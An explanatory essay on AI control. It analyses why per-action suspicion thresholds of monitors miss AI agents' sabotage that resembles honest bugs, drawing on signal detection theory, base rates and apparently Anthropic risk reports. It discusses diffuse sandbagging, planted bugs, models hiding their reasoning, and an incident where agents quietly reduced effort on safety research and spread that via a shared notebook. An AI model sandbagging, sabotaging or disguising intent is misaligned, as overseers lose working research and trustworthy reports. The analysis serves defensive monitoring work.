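# Why per-action suspicion thresholds miss sabotage that looks like honest error

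## What a suspicion threshold does and when sabotage looks like a mistake

AI companies use AI models as agents that write code, run experiments and move files over many steps, often with little human attention to any single step. Nobody can be certain that an agent is pursuing the goals its developers intended, so developers also set up a monitor, a model or person that reads the agent's actions and judges how suspicious they are. In the simplest arrangement, the monitor gives each action a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed per-action threshold. This works well against sabotage that looks unlike anything an honest agent would do, but badly against sabotage that looks like a mistake.

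Suppose that on Monday a coding agent copies a file of passwords and access keys to a server outside the company. On Thursday it writes a script to evaluate whether a new model is safe, but the script has a bug that silently drops every test case where the model's answer was too long. Most of the bad answers were long, so the new model looks safer than it is.

Whoever discovers the copied file has nearly all the evidence they need, because no task called for the transfer and honest agents almost never send secrets to strangers. The bug is harder to judge because programmers often drop rows from a dataset by accident. A reviewer can read every line of the script, reproduce the fault, measure how far it shifted the result, and still not know whether the agent meant it. The bug is therefore weakly incriminating, meaning that even after a full investigation, it is only slightly more likely to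 come from a saboteur than from an honest agent.

On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described simulations in which leading models, acting as autonomous agents, covertly changed code.

### From action to alarm

The monitor reads each action the agent takes and assigns it a suspicion score, say 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Software compares the score with a threshold, say 70. If the score is above the threshold, an alarm sounds, and a reviewer opens the record and decides whether to dismiss the matter, repair the damage or investigate the agent. Otherwise the work continues. Because a per-action threshold doesn't combine scores across actions, an agent that scores 60 twice a day for a year never sets off an alarm.

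The threshold exists because review takes a lot of work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them to read much of its internal agent traffic after the fact. Another automated stage removes common kinds of false alarm, and researchers then read on the order of 50 trajectories (records of an agent's run) a week, according to the company's description, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

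An invented example helps define the terms that describe how well such a loop performs. Suppose a company's agents make 1,010 file transfers, ten of which are thefts of secrets, and write 1,010 evaluation scripts, ten of which contain a planted bug. The honest error rate (the share of an honest agent's actions that contain an error) is 10% for scripts, so 100 of the 1,000 honest scripts also contain a bug. The monitor detects 40% of all bugs and cannot distinguish planted bugs from accidental ones.

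| Term | Meaning | Stolen secrets | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sabotage | Share of all actions that are sabotaged | 10 of 1,010 (1%) | 10 of 1,010 (1%) |
| Detection rate | Share of sabotaged actions that raise an alarm | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False-positive rate | Share of honest actions that raise an alarm | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real sabotage | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4 of 44 (9%) |
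| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | How many times more probable an alarm is under sabotage than under honesty | 900 | 10 |

The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, connects the base rate to the precision. Before any alarm, the odds that a given action is sabotage are 10 to 1,000, or 1 to 100. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. They become 900 to 100 for the file transfers, or nine real thefts for every false alarm, and 10 to 100 for the scripts, or one planted bug for every ten accidental ones.

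If the company bought a monitor that finds every bug, it would catch all the planted bugs but be no better at telling them from accidental ones. The detection rate for planted bugs would rise from 40% to 100%. But the monitor would also flag all 100 accidental bugs, raising the false-positive rate from 4% to 10%. Only 10 of the 110 flagged bugs would be planted, so precision would still be 9%.

### Error and intent

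The better monitor fails to help because a suspicion score mixes two judgements: whether something is wrong with the action, and whether the agent meant it. If sabotage always leaves something wrong, the probability of sabotage is a product:

P(sabotage) = P(something is wrong) × P(the agent meant it, given that something is wrong)

A score in the middle of the scale may therefore mean that an error is certain but probably innocent, or that it is doubtful but would be damning if confirmed. With the stolen secrets, the second factor, the probability of intent given the act, is close to one, so confirming the act nearly establishes intent. With the scripts, that factor is 10 in 110, so the product cannot rise above about 9%, however sure the monitor becomes that a bug is there.

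No threshold works well in this case. If the scores are calibrated probabilities and the company sets its threshold at 50%, no planted bug raises an alarm. If it sets the threshold at 5%, every confirmed bug raises an alarm, and ten out of eleven of those bugs are accidents. Real planted bugs may differ a little from real accidents, which would help the monitor tell them apart. How much it helps depends on how far the two sets of scores overlap.

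A confirmed bug is even weaker evidence about the agent than about the single script. Suppose one agent wrote all 1,010 scripts and left bugs in 110 of them, or 10.9%, where an honest agent would have left bugs in 10%. Any one confirmed bug is then only 1.09 times as likely to come from this agent as from an honest one. A reviewer who started with a 1% suspicion of the agent should raise it to about 1.1%.

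Anthropic's own monitors divide roughly into those that check for error and those that check for intent. One that checks mostly for error reads proposed code changes and looks for common mistakes, obvious security holes and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does, according to Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The monitors of internal agent traffic that Mowshowitz describes have to look for deliberate sabotage of the assigned task, among other things.

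Anthropic's definition of misalignment shows how hard that second question is. In its August 2026 report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the company defines misalignment as a property of the computation inside the model, one that "need not be observable". A model that schemes without writing anything down counts as misaligned even if its output looks harmless. On Mowshowitz's reading, an honest mistake does not count, however much damage it does. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the difference between sabotage and error depend on something that a person reading the agent's actions cannot see. Besides the actions, a monitor can read the reasoning text that many models write before they act. If the agent writes there that it intends to spoil the evaluation, a weakly incriminating bug becomes strongly incriminating.

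### Diffuse and targeted sabotage of safety research

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, is the most detailed public treatment of this problem by a company. It lists eight pathways by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Two of them concern AI safety research, and Anthropic had already separated them in its *2025 pilot risk report*.

Anthropic calls the first of these pathways diffuse sandbagging (sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability). The model would write buggy code, report fake data, waste time on experiments, pursue unpromising ideas or give wrong answers to small questions such as what is causing a bug, and would do so somewhat more often than its real ability explains. Anthropic classes this as high in frequency and low in complexity. Each act is easy because the model only has to take a convenient opportunity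 to seem inept.

The other pathway is targeted sabotage, in which the model takes a few well-chosen actions, such as adding a very damaging bug to an important system or tampering with a key experiment to reverse its result. This is more complex because the model has to find an important opportunity and exploit it without getting caught. For this pathway, Anthropic focuses on actions that would be "fairly clearly misaligned if observed directly" but are rare enough for people to overlook.

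For each pathway the company rates how much various factors reduce the risk. It repeated the exercise in April for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Mitigating factor | Diffuse, February | Diffuse, April | Targeted, February | Targeted, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model probably lacks the inclination | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
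| Limited reliance on, or trust in, the model's work | Weak | Moderate | Not listed | Weak |
| Training that pushes the model to do its best | Weak | Weak | Not listed | Not listed |

Against targeted sabotage, Anthropic relies on researchers who watch the model work and on automated review of agent transcripts and code changes. It expects that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because one catch would set off a search for the rest, and most of the damage is reversible if people find it reasonably soon. The February report also says that a handful of "unambiguous" detected attempts could lead the company to withdraw a model from key work or monitor it far more closely. This argument depends on the detected attempts being unambiguous. Finding a dropped row in a dataset does not start a search, because the row, unlike a copied password file, could be an honest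 mistake.

Anthropic hopes to catch diffuse sabotage mainly through what the model writes. The company thinks it fairly likely that a model which sandbagged regularly would discuss its intentions in its reasoning text or other output often enough for someone to notice. But it also acknowledges that when the motive and method are both obvious from the context, the model may not need to reason about sandbagging at all, which leaves monitors with nothing to detect. In April Anthropic added that the resulting actions may look similar to innocent errors, and that Mythos Preview seemed more reliable than earlier models at keeping its reasoning covert. The weak rating is therefore a judgement about evidence of intent, and even a large improvement in finding bugs would not change it.

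The factor that Anthropic rated higher in April does not depend on intent. Human review, validation of important results and automated bug detection are meant to catch innocent errors, but they work equally well on planted bugs. A team that fixes the evaluation script undoes the damage even if it never learns whether the bug was deliberate. Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

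Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers the company's models as a whole, treats diffuse sandbagging separately. It claims that Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from reversible threats, explicitly excluding diffuse sandbagging, and then makes a separate claim that reaches the same conclusion for diffuse sandbagging. The 2026 LessWrong post *Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model* explains the reasoning for the first claim in four steps. A misaligned model would probably try several times, many of the attempts would happen where monitors look, monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then act. The first two steps are even more likely to hold for diffuse sabotage because it involves so many acts. The third step fails because a monitor can see an act without recognizing it as sabotage.

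According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the company also supports the separate claim by arguing that moderate slowdowns of research do no critical harm, that severe ones would be noticeable at the level of a whole project, and that its researchers stay involved and sceptical. Mowshowitz accepts that conscious sandbagging would probably come to light over time. He is less sure that people would notice a model that merely lacks motivation, and he thinks models already lack motivation to some degree.

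Anthropic did raise its overall rating of misalignment risk from very low to low around this time. But its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

An incident from the August report, retold in the same blog post, shows what low effort looks like from outside. Several Claude agents were working on a safety-research task and shared a notebook. One of them grew uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish old ones, and wrote this down. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores of their work stayed normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook. This was closer to conscientious objection than to sabotage, and the agents had recorded their reasons in plain words. Without the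 note, the researchers would have seen only slow progress on a hard problem.

### Why a saboteur needs many actions

A single bug like Thursday's seldom does much harm. Anthropic says it tries not to bet too heavily on any one experimental result, and tests a finding in more ways as it comes to rely on it. It also estimated in February that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard, because people took part in every critical piece of the work. To do catastrophic damage through diffuse sabotage, a model would have to underperform very often. A plausible bug in the one experiment that settles a decision is an exception, and it falls between Anthropic's two pathways because it would take a single action and leave no clear sign of guilt. The premise that a saboteur needs many actions therefore depends on the laboratory checking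 important results more than once.

Where the premise holds, defenders can look for patterns across many actions. A hundred bugs may form a pattern even if none of them means anything alone. In April Anthropic argued that, for this pathway, the scale of the risk and the chance of detection rise together. Rare and mild sandbagging might go unnoticed but would do little, while researchers who care about the quality of the work would notice frequent and severe sandbagging. This argument works only if people notice smaller amounts of sabotage than it takes to do serious harm, and a careful saboteur would try to keep its failures within what people expect from its work in other fields. In February Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging just by comparing a model's performance across areas of research, because the areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

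## Why the scores of sabotage and honest error overlap

In practice, the suspicion scores of sabotage and honest work overlap, and a threshold placed in the overlap misses some sabotage and flags some honest work. A company could catch all the sabotage without a false alarm only if every planted bug scored higher than every honest action. The theory of this trade-off grew out of work on electronic receivers. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) analyzes how an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage for a fixed time should decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. Psychologists then applied the theory to hearing and memory, and it is now also used to study lie detection, jury verdicts and factory inspection. For a monitor, sabotage is the signal, and honest work, including mistakes, is the noise.

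### Two bell curves and a threshold

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard model and its formulas. The scores of honest actions form one bell curve, and the scores of sabotaged actions form another of the same width. The sabotage curve lies further to the right because sabotaged actions score higher on average. The distance between the two averages is called d' ("d prime") and is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores scatter around their average. When d' is 0, the curves coincide and the monitor does no better than chance.

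A threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The share of the sabotage curve to the right of the line is the detection rate, and the share of the honest curve to the right is the false-positive rate. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, d' is 2 and the threshold lies half a standard deviation above the honest average. The detection rate is 93%, but the false-positive rate is 31%, far too high for a company whose agents take thousands of actions a day. Moving the threshold to 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average cuts the false-positive rate to 1%, but it also cuts the detection rate to 37%. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once, which would require reducing the overlap between the curves.

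In symbols, if the threshold lies t standard deviations above the honest average,

false-positive rate = Φ(−t)

detection rate = Φ(d' − t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (average 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x.

Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. People often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged action scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d'/√2), where d' is the distance between their means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

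| Separation (d') | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |

Reviewers of AI safety research seem to belong in the upper half of this table. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.59 for human auditors and 0.73 to 0.74 for the strongest AI models. These scores would correspond to a d' of about 0.3 and 0.9, although both groups judged whole research projects rather than single actions.

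### What a high AUROC can hide

An AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a detection rate of only 14% when the company can tolerate false alarms on one honest action in a thousand. The detection rate is so much lower because the AUROC averages detection rates over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A monitor that caught no sabotage at those rates would lose at most 0.01 of its AUROC, since most of the AUROC comes from thresholds too lax for anyone to use.

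Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this gap on monitors that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. None of the monitors looked for sabotage, but the statistics are the same. A monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957, and one that predicted whether the model would refuse a request had 0.935. Both also used the visible text. With thresholds set to keep false alarms within 5%, they detected 64% and 72% of their targets, respectively. A third monitor, which predicted whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 cases at the same false-alarm limit. Those last two figures aren't fully comparable, because Gao computed the AUROC over single runs but counted alarms over groups of ten.

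AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm budget can move in opposite directions. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at false-alarm rates under 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The improvement did not hold for a version tuned for the 5% budget, which detected 57% where the original had detected 72%.

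The bell-curve model is too simple to fit all of Gao's results. The thresholds for the high-stakes and refusal monitors were stricter than intended, with actual false-positive rates of 0.7% and 2.4%. At those rates, curves of equal width would give detection rates of about 48% and 57%, but Gao measured 64% and 72%. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal widths is particularly suspect. If the average sabotage score is one honest standard deviation above the average honest score, making the sabotage curve twice as wide as the honest one raises the detection rate at 1% false positives from 9% to 25%, even though the AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.67.

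So the table can underestimate how much sabotage is detected in general. But a wide sabotage curve means that some sabotage is blatant and some is subtle, and the additional detections at a strict threshold come from the blatant sabotage. When all the sabotage resembles honest error, a strict threshold doesn't produce these additional detections.

### The best possible rule

A cleverer rule might catch more sabotage at the same false-positive rate, but only up to a limit, which Neyman and Pearson worked out in 1933 in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They distinguished two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one, and compared them to convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that which error is worse depends on the consequences, and that mathematics can't settle this. Mathematics can only be used to find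 a rule that holds one error at a chosen rate and makes the other as rare as possible.

Neyman and Pearson showed that, among all rules with a given false-positive rate, the one with the highest detection rate flags exactly those actions whose evidence has a likelihood ratio above some constant k. This result is now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The likelihood-ratio rule catches at least as much sabotage as any rival rule with the same false-positive rate. Actions that both rules flag count equally for each, so the comparison depends only on the actions that one rule flags and the other doesn't. Because the false-positive rates match, the actions that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags contain the same share of all honest actions, s, as those that only the rival flags. The actions that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags have ratios above k, so together they contain at least k × s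 of all sabotage. Those that only the rival flags have ratios of k or less, so together they contain at most k × s.

For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the relation, which for a score t standard deviations above the honest average is

likelihood ratio = exp(d' × t − d'²/2)

A threshold on the score is therefore also a threshold on the likelihood ratio, and no other way of using the same scores can improve on the figures in the table. The formula also gives the strength of the evidence behind a borderline alarm. If d' is 1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, an action exactly at the threshold is only about six times as probable under sabotage as under honesty.

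The lemma requires knowing exactly how the evidence is distributed under both sabotage and honest error, and nobody knows this for sabotage by AI agents. Neyman and Pearson also showed that the best rule for detecting one alternative may not be the best for another, so a monitor tuned to catch stolen passwords may be poor at ranking planted bugs by suspicion. For planted bugs, the lemma is mainly useful for setting an upper limit on how well any monitor can detect them, and a simple assumption about honest error is enough to calculate that limit.

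### The limit set by honest error

Bell curves treat suspicion as a matter of degree. With a planted bug, much of the evidence comes down to a single fact, which is whether the script contains an error. Suppose that sabotage always produces an error, and that its errors look just like honest ones. An investigator is then certain to find an error if the action was sabotage, and finds one with a probability equal to the honest error rate if it wasn't. Dividing the two probabilities gives

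likelihood ratio of an error = 1 / honest error rate

Suppose a saboteur always leaves a bug. If honest agents leave one in 5% of their scripts, a bug is 20 times as probable under sabotage as under honesty, and if they leave one in 0.1%, it is 1,000 times as probable. Studying the bug more closely doesn't help distinguish sabotage from error, because we assume its details are just as common in accidental bugs.

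This also limits what any threshold can do. A monitor that flags every error and nothing else has a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate equal to the honest error rate. To lower the false-positive rate further, it must leave some errors unflagged, and because sabotage and honest errors look alike, the selection can only be random. With an honest error rate of 5%, flagging one error in five lowers the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 20%.

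| Honest error rate | Likelihood ratio of an error | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.95 | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.975 | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.995 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9995 | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for a perfect investigator. At an honest error rate of 5%, the AUROC is about as high as for bell curves with a d' of 3, but the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% is 2%, compared with 46% for the bell curves.

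The last column also shows that an error is stronger evidence of sabotage when the agent is more reliable. If an agent improves from one bug in 20 scripts to one in 1,000, each bug carries 50 times as much weight as evidence. This helps defenders as long as someone still checks the agent's work. If people check less as models improve, as Anthropic expects, the most incriminating errors may go unnoticed.

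As before, the ratio is much weaker evidence about the agent than about the single script. The relevant error rate is the one for that kind of task, because an agent that fails on one in a thousand scripts on average may still fail on one in ten of the hardest.

### When planted errors look different

One assumption behind the limit of 1 divided by the honest error rate is that sabotage always produces an error. This doesn't always hold, because an agent that deliberately pursues an unpromising idea may carry it out flawlessly. If only half of all sabotage produces an error, the likelihood ratio of an error is half as large.

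Planted errors may also differ from accidents in ways that an investigator can see. In that case a further factor enters:

likelihood ratio = (1 / honest error rate) × (share of planted errors with the feature / share of honest errors with the feature)

Thursday's bug dropped long answers, which made the new model look better. Suppose that 90% of planted bugs favor the new model, but only 50% of accidental ones do. With an honest error rate of 5%, a bug has a likelihood ratio of 20 before we consider whether it favors the new model. The ratio rises to 36 (20 × 1.8) if it does and falls to 4 (20 × 0.2) if it doesn't. The average over honest bugs is still 20, so this feature can make some bugs more suspicious only by making others less suspicious.

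Unusual harm can be much stronger evidence of sabotage than the direction of an error. If half of all planted bugs reverse the main result of an experiment but only one accidental bug in 50 does, a bug that reverses the result has a likelihood ratio of 25. Shenoy and colleagues applied a similar idea when they instructed auditors not to count reasonable errors that left the main conclusion unchanged. An error is also more suspicious if it is out of character for the agent and convenient for a saboteur. For example, if an agent has handled long answers correctly in a hundred earlier scripts, its honest error rate on them is probably well below 5%, so a sudden failure in the one script that decides a release is suspicious on both counts.

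Such features are easy to overrate, because almost every bug is unusual in some respect on close inspection. Neyman and Pearson discuss an old form of this problem. The mathematician Bertrand doubted that the improbability of a tight group of stars could show that they belonged together. Borel replied that such tests can work if one chooses the right characteristic to measure. For a bug, that means knowing how often honest bugs share the feature. A reviewer who notices that a bug was convenient, but doesn't know how many accidental bugs would have seemed equally convenient, can't estimate the second factor.

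### Ambiguous evidence and weak monitors

So far we have assumed a perfect investigator, so all the overlap has come from the evidence. Real monitors add more overlap. Landy illustrates these two sources with a person on a foggy night who thinks that someone is approaching. The person's impression varies partly because the fog thickens and thins, and partly because their nerve cells respond differently to the same sight.

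Planted bugs and honest errors can get similar suspicion scores for two reasons. First, the same faulty line can be an accident in one script and deliberate in another. Second, the monitor may miss the line, or detect it but underestimate how unlikely such a mistake is for so capable an agent. This second kind of overlap should be most common with a weak monitor, one less capable than the agent it watches.

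If the two sources of scatter are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

d' = distance between the averages / √(variance from the evidence + variance from the monitor)

Improving a monitor can therefore help much more with one kind of sabotage than with another, even if d' is the same for both. Suppose a company's monitor has a d' of 1 both for stolen passwords and for planted bugs, so that it detects 9% of each at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the passwords, the monitor contributes eight ninths of the variance in scores, so a perfect monitor would have a d' of 3 and detect 75% at the same false-positive rate. For the bugs, nearly all the variance comes from the evidence, so a perfect monitor would still detect about 9%.

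A company can't tell from an ROC curve alone which of these situations it is in. Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, made this point about listeners who had to say whether a faint tone was present in noise. A flawless observer of an uncertain signal can have the same detection and false-alarm rates as a flawed observer of a signal that is specified exactly. His group separated the two by experiment. Human listeners, unlike an ideal listener, don't remember the tone's exact frequency, starting time and duration. So the researchers played a louder burst that matched the tone in all three, and the listener only had to say whether the faint tone had been added to it. When listeners no longer had to remember the tone, they produced a different pattern of results, which looked as if some extra noise remained.

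Something similar should work for monitors. Researchers could show the monitor where the bug is, tell it how often this agent makes such mistakes, and see how much its scores improve. Any improvement would show how much of the overlap came from the monitor not knowing these facts. The remaining overlap is an upper limit on how much comes from the evidence itself, since other faults in the monitor may cause some of it.

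### Why recalibration does not help

A monitor's scores are calibrated if they match the real frequency of sabotage, so that one in five actions scored at 20% is sabotage. Monitors' scores are often miscalibrated, and developers can correct them by converting each old score into a new one, such as 60 into 4% and 80 into 15%. This does not change the ROC curve as long as higher old scores become higher new scores.

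Converting suspicion scores to a new scale does not change which actions an alarm can flag, as long as the conversion preserves their order. An alarm depends only on whether an action scores above the threshold, and for every threshold on the old scale there is one on the new scale that flags the same actions. If a planted bug scored 62 and an accidental one scored 65, the planted bug will still score lower after the conversion. Tanner made the same argument for likelihood ratios and their logarithms, which look very different but lead to the same decisions.

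The bell-curve model can therefore apply even when the raw scores are badly skewed, as long as some order-preserving conversion turns both sets of scores into bell curves. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), a paper on mammography, calls this a typical assumption in the field.

Calibration helps reviewers judge how seriously to take an alarm and helps a company choose its threshold, but it can't fix the order in which the monitor ranks actions. Suppose a monitor judges an able agent by its own standards and assumes that bugs are 50 times as common as they really are for this agent. If it makes the same mistake about every script, it understates every bug's weight as evidence of sabotage by the same factor. Recalibration corrects the numbers but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the monitor catches no more sabotage than before.

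A monitor that misjudges the honest error rate by different amounts on different tasks also ranks actions less accurately by suspicion. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 honest scripts, half of them simple and half hard. It accidentally introduces a bug in 0.1% of the simple scripts and 10% of the hard ones, so there are 50 accidental bugs in simple scripts and 5,000 in hard ones. Sabotage is equally common in both. A monitor that uses these rates can catch half of the sabotage with 50 false alarms by flagging only the bugs in simple scripts. A monitor that finds every bug but gives them all the same score would catch about 1% of the sabotage with the same number of false alarms.

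Rescaling the second monitor's scores won't help, because it gives both kinds of bug the same score. Calibrating it separately for simple and hard scripts would help, but this creates a new, better monitor that takes account of script difficulty, which the original ignored, and so ranks the actions differently. This helps less if sabotage is concentrated in hard tasks, where honest errors are common anyway.

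### What a stronger monitor can change

A stronger monitor can reduce the overlap that comes from overlooked bugs and misjudged abilities. How much this helps depends on the threshold. Suppose honest agents leave bugs in 5% of scripts, and planted bugs look just like accidental ones. A monitor that finds 40% of all bugs and gives all other scripts the same score has an AUROC of 0.69. One that finds every bug has an AUROC of 0.975. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, both detect 20% of the sabotage. The weaker monitor finds bugs in 2% of honest scripts, so only half of the scripts where it finds a bug can be flagged. The stronger one finds bugs in 5% of honest scripts, so only a fifth can be flagged. The stronger monitor detects more sabotage only if the company accepts a false-positive rate above 2%.

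Some of the overlap comes from the evidence itself, and a more capable monitor can't remove it. Gao gives a general version of this limit. If a fixed model computes its activations from a text, those activations contain no information about the outcome that the text lacks, so the best possible decision based on them is no better than the best one based on the whole text. Likewise, a monitor's suspicion score can't separate two actions better than the material it reads allows. A monitor may fall far short of that limit, and then a more capable one is worth the money. Once it gets close, further progress depends on new evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning or its record on similar tasks.

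## Base rates and the cost of false alarms

Sabotaged actions can be so rare among honest ones that even a good monitor's alarms are mostly false. Computer security researchers faced the same problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which read a network's activity logs and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how low such a system's false alarm rate must be for its alarms to be useful.

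### Twenty records in a million

Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million audit records (log entries) a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records contain evidence of an intrusion. One security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

Suppose the system flags all 20 intrusive records and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the rest. That makes 20 true alarms and 10 false ones. A third of the alarms are false, even though the system misses nothing and hardly ever errs on an honest record. The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

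precision = (b × detection rate) / (b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

where b is the base rate, here 20 in a million.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the target is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only a 1% chance of having it, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people who do by about a hundred to one.

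Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. Precision depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate, so halving the detection rate lowers precision as much as doubling the false-positive rate. But a system that already catches 70% of intrusions can gain little precision by catching more, while its false-positive rate can easily be a hundred times too high.

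The inputs were educated guesses, and Axelsson called them subjective. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a longer version of the argument, compared the requirement with published results and concluded that at least some kinds of intrusion detection were far from meeting it.

### A hundred sabotaged actions in 100,000

Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are sabotage. This base rate of 0.1% is fifty times Axelsson's, which should make the monitor's job easier. But if the sabotage resembles honest error, its scores overlap with those of honest actions much more than the scores of break-ins overlap with those of ordinary log entries. The detection rates in the table come from the bell-curve model, with a separation (d') of 1 and, for comparison, 3.

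| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms, d' = 1 | Precision, d' = 1 | True alarms, d' = 3 | Precision, d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 9 | 0.9% | 75 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2 | 1.8% | 46 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.3 | 3.2% | 24 | 70% |

A stricter threshold eventually produces a list of mostly real alarms when d' is 3, but never gets close when d' is 1. At a d' of 1, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% removes nine tenths of the false alarms but also four fifths of the true ones, so precision only doubles. At 0.01%, reviewers get about ten alarms a day, and sabotage causes about one alarm every three days.

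### When an alarm is worth its cost

A company might still accept a precision of 1% if sabotage does enough damage. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that an alarm would have prevented. If p is the probability of sabotage in the light of the evidence, raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × F on average and staying silent costs p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

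p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of sabotage after seeing the evidence. These equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the company should raise an alarm only if

likelihood ratio > odds against sabotage × F / M

where the odds against sabotage are those before any evidence. In the example they are 999 to 1.

If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any action that is at least ten times as probable under sabotage as under honesty. With a d' of 1, this threshold gives about 254 false alarms and 3.6 true ones a day. Without any alarms, the day's sabotage would do as much harm as 10,000 false alarms. The true alarms prevent as much harm as 358 false alarms would do, but the monitor also raises 254 false alarms, so the best possible threshold reduces the total harm by about 1%.

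If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio falls to about one. The monitor should then flag nearly a third of all honest work, or about 31,000 actions a day. At that point the company is no longer selecting suspicious actions and needs a cheaper way to check nearly everything.

At the other extreme, a miss may do no more harm than a false alarm, and the evidence must then have a likelihood ratio of 999 to justify an alarm. A monitor with a d' of 1 would catch one sabotaged action every few hundred thousand years. A bell curve is unreliable so far from its center, but in practice the best policy is never to raise an alarm.

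When planted errors look exactly like accidental ones, it is easier to work out when alarms stop being worthwhile. If 5% of honest actions contain an error, the 99,900 honest actions contain about 5,000 errors, alongside the 100 planted ones, so each catch comes with about 50 false alarms. If a miss does less harm than 50 false alarms, the company does best by never raising an alarm. A stricter threshold would not change this, because it would reduce catches and false alarms in the same proportion.

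The answer also depends on what an alarm leads to. If a reviewer only repairs the faulty script, an alarm about an accidental bug is still useful, because the company wanted that bug fixed too. F may then be close to zero or even negative, and flagging every bug makes sense at any base rate. If the alarm starts an investigation of the agent, F is large and M may be small. If the investigation leads to the right decision about a real saboteur only one time in 50, the harm that an alarm prevents by exposing the saboteur is a fiftieth of what it would be with a conclusive investigation, and the likelihood ratio needed to justify the alarm is 50 times as high. A company can therefore have good reason to repair every bug it finds but treat very few of them as grounds for suspicion.

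### What a false alarm costs

Reviewer time is the easiest burden to estimate. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the 1,008 daily alarms at a false-positive rate of 1% take 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. The 102 alarms at 0.1% take 17 hours. For comparison, Anthropic researchers read about 50 flagged records of internal agent traffic a week. Ten minutes may be enough to see that a file transfer was harmless, but probably not to decide whether a programmer's error was deliberate.

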